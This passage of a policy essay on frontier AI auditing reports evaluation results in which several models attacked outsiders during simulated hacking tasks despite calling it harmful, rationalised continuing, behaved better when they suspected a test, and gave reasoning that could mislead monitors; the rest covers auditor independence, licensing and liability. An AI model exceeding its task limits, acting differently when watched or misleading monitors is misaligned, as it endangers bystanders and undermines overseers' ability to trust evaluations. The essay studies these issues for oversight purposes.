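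With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but it kept attacking. With all 16, it continued in all 25 replays. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in three of 25. Of the seven models in the main comparison, only Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. The other six often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm. For some of them, the gap between what they said and what they did shrank when the researchers asked only whether the developer was real.

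An auditor should therefore be wary of interviewing a model about its values. If Halden's auditor asked the file agent whether it would delete another team's work, a sincere-sounding "no" would be weak evidence of what the agent would do five hours into a difficult task.

Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for thinking that the developer was simulated. In 90% of its answers to that question, it cited a project file showing that the developer used an AI coding assistant, as many real programmers do. It sometimes cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the whole setting was artificial. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning because the bad arguments always supported continuing. They suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task, but they lacked the training records to check.

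### Fewer attacks, more suspicion

To find out whether the July attack was an isolated event, AISI also wrote 100 simulated hacking tasks, each starting after several failed attempts, and counted how often models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The models again ran without their cyber safeguards, so the measured rates are not those that customers would see.

| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery | Main stated reason for stopping short |
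|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
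| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, since a model that stops because it cannot open an email account may continue once it can. The 8% for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, because the model ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs. The difference between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 is still striking, because Anthropic had rated the two models' behaviour as roughly comparable in a broader assessment.

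The three newest Claude models in the table, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, rarely or never attacked. They were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their conduct. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, and identified the test's purpose 45% of the time when asked afterwards.

The improvement therefore has two possible explanations, and both could be partly true. Anthropic may have trained the newer models to respect limits, in which case they would also avoid attacking strangers during real work. Or the models may have behaved well because they recognised the test, and might still attack someone in a situation that did not look like one. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the first explanation, suggests that better training contributed. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to training.

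More runs of the same kind would not settle this. By the 3/*n* rule, 300 clean runs would at best support an upper bound of about 1% on Opus 5.5's attack rate in tests like these. An auditor could exclude the runs in which the model mentioned a test, and if there were 200 of those, the remaining 100 would support a bound of about 3%. But the model may have suspected a test in those 100 runs too without writing it down. Anthropic's alignment researchers, who used this filter to choose their own case studies, concede that it is far from enough.

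GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, may have attacked more often than it would have in a real network, because in 89% of runs it correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise testers to treat such attacks as important evidence. The attacks broke the task's rules even in a simulation, and models sometimes believe that real surroundings are simulated, as Mythos 5 did in July. OpenAI found signs of that belief in 0.76% of its internal traffic, where the work was real. An auditor who follows this advice will give bad results nearly full weight and discount good ones. This is cautious, but it leaves the developer of a well-behaved model with little hope of proving its good behavior through simulations alone.

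### What auditors can do about it

Testers can make a test harder to recognize by making it more realistic, for example by copying a company's actual files and giving the model an ordinary, tedious job. Details can still reveal the test, however. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that an agent in one of its sealed test environments had identified the institute by name, despite countermeasures, and worked out who was operating it. Real internet access makes the most convincing setting, but in July it put strangers at risk. AISI no longer enables it by default, which makes its tests safer but easier for a model to recognize.

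Auditors can instead read records of real use, where there is no test for the model to recognise. The main difficulty is the amount of material. After disclosing three break-ins by its models in July, Anthropic realised that its search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed a group in which the models had internet access, and it found a fourth case in that group. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those without finding another case as serious. An outside auditor could not repeat that work without the company's computers, and would have to decide how much to trust one Claude model's review of another's transcripts.

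A model's explanation of its actions can also mislead reviewers. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed what Mythos 5 did in one of the company's own incidents, because the model's reasoning made its actions sound legitimate. A monitor that also compared the agent's actions with a list of permitted targets would be harder to mislead. Records of real use become available only after release, when any harm they show has already happened.

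An auditor with access to a model's internals can look for signs that the model suspects a test but doesn't say so, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Researchers can also dampen the internal activity linked to that suspicion and rerun the scenario. If Opus 5.5 still refused to attack, the case that better training explains its refusal would be much stronger. If it attacked, the auditor would have to check that the dampening had not simply damaged its judgment. Few outside auditors have the access to try this on a leading commercial model.

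## Who pays, licenses and checks the auditors

Even an auditor with good access and realistic tests has to be willing to report what it finds. Under the Illinois law and the July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act, the audited company chooses and pays the auditor.

Suppose Halden asks two firms to bid for its next audit. The first asks for $1 million and six months, and last year it criticised another client for missing security logs. The second asks for $400,000 and six weeks, and has never reported a material deviation. Halden can hire the second firm without asking anyone to lie, and both firms know it. Banning fees that depend on the result only partly helps, because an auditor who reports problems this year can still lose the contract next year.

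### Gujarat's pollution auditors

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which were required to have yearly pollution audits. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who needed certification from the state's pollution regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants.

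About half the plants kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technicians repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, the randomly assigned auditors also earned a bonus for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter (soot and dust). The technicians' measurements showed that 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which suggests that auditors chose numbers that would pass.

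Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a standard. The improvement held when Duflo and colleagues compared plants audited by the same firm under each system, so it did not depend on finding more honest auditors. Pollution from the plants also fell by a modest amount, about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, and the dirtiest plants accounted for most of the drop.

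The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment cannot establish how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements. But it shows that certification was not enough to keep auditors honest while their clients could replace them.

Illinois or Congress could copy the payment system fairly easily. Developers would pay into a fund, and a regulator would assign each developer an auditor from an approved list and pay the auditor from the fund. A developer might reasonably object to an auditor who had just worked for its main rival, so the regulator could let each developer reject one auditor.

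Repeating the measurements would be harder for an AI model than for a chimney, because no instrument measures whether a model's risks are acceptable. A second team could still rerun 400 dangerous requests, or reread 200 of the transcripts that the first team had marked as harmless, and the regulator could pay bonuses for accuracy on these checks. To check the larger judgments, the regulator would have to compare one expert's opinion with another's.

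### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron until Enron collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, including consulting. An auditor in that position can lose the fees for its other services as well as the audit fee if it annoys the client.

Carl Bass, an Andersen partner whose group advised on difficult accounting questions, objected to some of Enron's transactions. Enron complained, and in March 2001 Andersen removed Bass from Enron matters. That autumn Enron admitted it had overstated several years of profits by nearly $600 million, and in December it filed for bankruptcy. Andersen staff had destroyed Enron documents, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then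 the firm had given up auditing.

The Transparency Coalition cites Andersen's collapse to show how much an auditor stakes on its reputation. That is true, but the risk of collapse did not make Andersen careful in time. The partners who kept Enron happy benefited every year, while the damage to the whole firm came later and might never have come. A bad AI audit could go unnoticed for longer, because a danger it missed might not cause harm for years.

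Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors' work. Companies still pay for their own audits, but the act made a committee of independent directors, rather than executives, responsible for hiring the auditor.

The oversight board's inspectors still find many deficient audits. In about 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Inspectors tend to pick riskier audits, so the rate for all audits was probably lower. But AI auditors have little of the detailed standards and long experience that accountants have, so a legislature that requires AI audits without paying anyone to inspect the auditors should expect a higher rate of deficient audits.

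### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City has required independent audits of some AI systems since 2023. Local Law 144 covers software that employers use to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. An auditor must check the software for bias every year, for example by comparing how often it selects men and women. The employer must post the results and tell candidates that it uses the software, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains. The city's rules bar auditors who helped develop the software or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor.

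Few employers posted the required documents. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that the law did not cover theirs because a person made the final decision. The public could not tell these employers from those ignoring the law, which is why Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance".

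The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, did not do much better. In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published a review of its work from July 2023 to June 2025. His staff examined 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the department had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints. Complaints are a weak safeguard because job applicants often do not know that software screened them.

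The audits also varied. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city left auditors to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors could leave out some periods of past data as long as they disclosed this in the report.

Illinois should find it easier to tell who has to comply, because only a few companies, all well known, train frontier models and earn more than $500 million a year. A missing report would stand out. But the attorney general's office still has to notice when a report is shallow, and New York's experience suggests that it won't unless the state hires people to check.

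### Disclosure, registration and licences

Illinois relies heavily on auditors to disclose their own conflicts of interest. Disclosure helps careful readers, but they learn of a conflict only after the audit is over, and they have no other report to rely on that year.

California's AB 1405 will require auditors to register and avoid conflicts of interest. The state does not have to test applicants, so registration will be weak evidence that an auditor is competent.

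One of the FRONTIER Act's two sets of rules covers the yearly compliance audit. The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and from making any payment depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with expertise in frontier model safety, but does not need a licence.

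The bill does not define "financial interest". If the phrase covers only shares and loans, an accounting firm could audit Halden for $1 million and sell it $5 million of consulting in the same year, a higher ratio of consulting fees to audit fees than Andersen's. If it also covers business relationships, it could exclude most large firms, since many of them buy AI from the companies they would audit.

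IVOs that assess the largest developers would need a licence. To get one, an applicant would have to show its independence from the AI industry, report where its money comes from, and check its staff and leaders for conflicts of interest. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could consult panels of experts on whether to grant a licence. The lead assessor would also have to certify in each report that the IVO had no conflicts of interest.

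The scheme makes it hard for an IVO to be independent of the industry. An IVO could earn all its income from the few developers large enough to need one, and losing a single client might force it to dismiss a third of its staff. A nonprofit could avoid this by relying on donations, but some of its donors might own shares in AI companies. The bill leaves these questions to the Under Secretary's regulations, and its section on IVOs does not repeat the ban on fees that depend on the result.

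The White House accord is looser still. The head of a firm that sells AI assurance points out that it does not define who may assess a company, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai, *Schellman CEO*, 2026). A firm could help design a developer's safety controls and then be hired to judge them. Another working auditor argues that rules would also protect careful auditors from cheaper, less careful competitors (Federal News Network, *I audit tech companies for a living*, 2026). Both writers would benefit from rules that favour established firms, but Halden's two bidders show that their concerns are reasonable.

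### When an IVO must lose its licence

The July text lists six findings that would require the Under Secretary to revoke a licence:

- the plan that the IVO submitted with its application is materially misleading or inaccurate;
- the IVO departs from that plan in a way that materially impairs its work;
- a material change compromises its independence from the AI industry;
- models it verified turn out not to have acceptable levels of risk mitigation, unless it had identified the problem and the developer failed to act;
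- new technology makes its methods obsolete;
- it fails to meet its other duties under the section on IVOs.

The fourth finding gives an IVO a strong reason to record every doubt. If Halden's IVO recommends 80 corrections, it can later say that it warned about almost anything, but Halden would have trouble telling which five mattered. The Under Secretary could discourage this by requiring IVOs to rank their recommendations.

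The fifth finding could affect every IVO at once. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. If a new kind of model made the standard tests useless, the Under Secretary would have to either revoke all the licences, leaving nobody to assess the new models, or pretend the old methods still worked. A deadline for updating an IVO's methods would be more sensible than immediate revocation.

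The threat of revocation is also less credible when there are few IVOs. After Andersen's collapse, four large accounting firms remained. In 2005, one of them, KPMG, admitted that it had helped clients evade taxes through fraudulent shelters, and federal prosecutors agreed to defer its prosecution. Many observers thought the prosecutors were afraid of losing another big auditor. If only three IVOs can assess frontier models, an Under Secretary will hesitate to revoke the license of one.

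The bill forbids IVOs from knowingly misrepresenting or omitting important facts, but the section on IVOs sets fines only for developers. An official who caught an IVO in a minor lie could therefore do little except revoke its licence. Smaller penalties, such as a fine or a six-month ban on new clients, would be easier to impose.

### Competing private verifiers

Fathom, which promotes IVOs, argues that under the FRONTIER Act the government sets one public standard for the result it wants, licensed organizations compete to develop better ways to test for it, and the government removes organizations whose work fails in practice. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, similarly prefers licensing to writing technical standards into law, because the law would be hard to update as AI and good practice change.

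Audits benefit from using more than one method. An IVO that concentrates on reading transcripts will miss different things from one that concentrates on examining the model's internal activity, whereas a single government laboratory might repeat the same mistake with every developer. Private organizations can also usually hire faster and pay more than the government.

Competition leads to better methods only if the customer wants them. Airlines compete on price and comfort because passengers can judge both. An IVO's customer is the developer, who can most easily judge the cost, the delay and the number of embarrassing findings. The people the assessment is meant to protect do not choose the IVO and may never have heard of it.

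Fathom relies on the threat of revocation to deter leniency, but catastrophic failures are rare, so a lenient IVO could keep its licence for many years. The threat would be much stronger if the government regularly repeated part of each IVO's work, as the technicians did in Gujarat. The July text allows such checks but does not require them.

A regulator could keep independent verification organisations (IVOs) competing without letting developers choose among them. IVOs would compete for licences and for the regulator's approval of their methods, and the regulator would assign them to developers and pay them from a common fund. An IVO with a reputation for finding problems would then get more work. The regulator would have to be able to recognise good work, but it would need that ability to grant licences anyway.

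### Government testers

Government testers don't depend on developers for work, so they can compare all the developers without risking future business. They can also use classified information about who might attempt an attack. The SAFE AI draft relies on government testers for these reasons.

Government testers answer to political leaders, and a president could weaken their audits by appointing a lenient director or leaving posts empty. In a private market, a politician would have to influence several organizations to get the same result. Government testers may also hope to work for a developer later at several times their salary, as may private testers.

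Government testers are better placed to estimate the threat from foreign attackers and to repeat a sample of private auditors' work, while private teams are better at supplying a wide range of skills at short notice. A system that used both would still need someone other than the developer to choose the private team.

Some doubts about auditors concern their beliefs and personal ties rather than money. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has long worried about AI. An auditor with strong views about AI risk may exaggerate a danger, and one with friends at the developer may overlook it. A rule against owning shares in the developer would not prevent either problem. Publishing the methods and evidence would help more,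 because readers could check whether they support the conclusion.

### Can the victims sue the auditor?

Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, an IVO that held a licence when it assessed a model would be immune from claims for losses that result when a catastrophic risk from that model materializes. The only exception would be a claim for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct.

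That exception is narrow. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a federal law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products, and recklessness does not meet it. The victim must prove the case by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in most civil suits. The victim also cannot demand the IVO's documents until the IVO has had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case. An IVO that acted consistently with its legal duties and the Under Secretary's rules cannot be guilty of wilful misconduct.

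Suppose criminals use Halden's model to destroy $2 billion worth of computer equipment and data at several hospitals, and Halden's IVO never tested the filter meant to prevent this and lied about it in its report. The IVO would lose its licence, but the hospitals could not sue it under this text, because nobody died or was seriously injured.

There is a good argument for giving auditors some protection from liability. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, a large sum for a nonprofit that tests AI. If it had to pay for $2 billion in damage, that money would cover less than 4%, and METR would no longer exist. Few insurers would cover such a risk at a price a small organization could afford. Without protection, the most careful auditors might refuse the work and leave it to firms with nothing to lose.

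But the July text protects careless auditors as fully as careful ones. Congress could instead let victims sue a negligent IVO and cap damages at, say, ten times its fee. An IVO that charged $2 million would then risk $20 million, enough to make its managers check the filter but small enough to insure. The hospitals would still have to recover most of their losses from Halden.

### Should a passed audit protect the developer?

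The immunity in the FRONTIER Act's section on IVOs does not cover developers, though some supporters of private verification have wanted to protect developers too. An early version of California's SB 813 would have protected developers of certified models against claims for injury and property damage. The legislature dropped this protection, and under the final law a court may treat an auditor's use of an approved standard as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

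A legal shield would give developers a strong reason to accept voluntary audits. Developers would also know in advance what they have to do, whereas a jury decides after the event whether they took reasonable care. A developer that has done everything a competent auditor asked may feel it deserves some certainty.

The shield would have serious drawbacks. It would make a lenient auditor far more valuable, because Halden would be choosing a firm whose approval could save it $2 billion in a lawsuit. After passing the audit, Halden would also have less reason to fix a danger that its own staff discovered a month later. If the law protected both the developer and the auditor, the hospitals would bear the loss, although they had no say in the model or the audit.

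California's compromise avoids most of this. Halden could show the jury that an auditor had applied a recognised standard, and the hospitals could reply that the auditor never looked at the filter. A thorough audit would help Halden more than a shallow one, so Halden would have some reason to pay for it. The compromise works less well for a compliance audit, which may show only that Halden kept modest promises it wrote itself. A judge would need to explain that difference to the jury.

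### Whom the White House signatories have named

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a list of outside evaluators and linked it to the White House accord. All six signatories have until December 31 to hire an auditor. It was unclear in early December which auditors Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX would choose.

| Company | Evaluator | Announced work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risk assessments, with access similar to an employee's |
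| Anthropic | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | Evaluation; subject not specified in the announcement of the list |
| Anthropic | Accenture, a consulting firm | Embedded evaluation |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and a further test of its monitors |
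| OpenAI | Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the developer they evaluate or depend on it financially. That principle is harder to apply to Accenture, which announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025. Under the partnership, about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude so that they could help other companies use it. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, and its evaluators may be scrupulous, but a firm that earns money by installing a product has a reason to avoid alarming the product's buyers.

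Goodfire has a different conflict of interest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. Goodfire will publish some of its findings, but they will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make improvements. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it does more to add skills to OpenAI's team than to check OpenAI's claims.

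Apollo Research has negotiated better terms. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not request a removal because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction weakens the evidence. It can publish what OpenAI employees tell it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain these limits as essential to the project.

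Altman promised in September to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive, and Mowshowitz also concludes that it falls short of the promise. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, but OpenAI could change them for the next group of evaluators.

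Each of the four OpenAI projects examines part of how OpenAI trains, tests or monitors its models, and none is an audit of the whole company. OpenAI could keep its promise under the accord through such projects without the public learning whether its security would prevent theft.

### Too few people for the work

METR is on both lists and had already examined Google and Meta. Its experience makes it a sensible choice, but if its methods miss a danger, that danger could go unnoticed at several companies. A developer that quarrelled with METR would also have few equally experienced organizations to turn to.

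The teams are small. Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. Transluce's project will last six weeks, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. If all six signatories needed something like Apollo's project twice a year, covering that one subject would take 288 person-months a year, or 24 people working full time. Adding biological weapons, hacking, protection against theft and management at the same level of effort would bring the total to about 120 people.

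An industry this rich could train 120 people. But developers employ many of the people who can already do this work, and a nonprofit cannot offer them shares. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026), a public radio report, describes doubts about both the independence of evaluators and the state of their science, so new staff would also have to develop some of the methods they were hired to use.

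The large accounting and security firms could supply people sooner. They know how to sample records, interview staff and document a finding so that another auditor can check it. Most know much less about testing a model for dangerous abilities. Desai argues that audits need both kinds of expertise, and cites a new service from the accountants' professional body, the AICPA, and the AI assurance company AIUC. The service combines an established examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would allow similar partnerships by letting an IVO subcontract part of an assessment to specialists, as long as it remained responsible for the whole.

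The government is short of people too. Sexton puts CAISI's annual budget at $15 million. METR raised nearly five times that, $71 million, in six months, although it may spend the money over several years. With no other funding, CAISI could spend an average of at most $2.5 million a year on each of the six signatories. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a thorough audit of one company, at the third of their four levels, would cost several million dollars.

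A shortage of IVOs could delay the FRONTIER Act's adequacy assessments indefinitely, because very large developers would not have to hire one until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first IVO with room for a client. If one small IVO with room for only one client qualified, that year would begin for every very large developer, and the Under Secretary would face pressure to license others quickly. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on the number, capacity and independence of IVOs. Its first report would be due a year after the bill became law, about six months after the deadline for the licensing rules.
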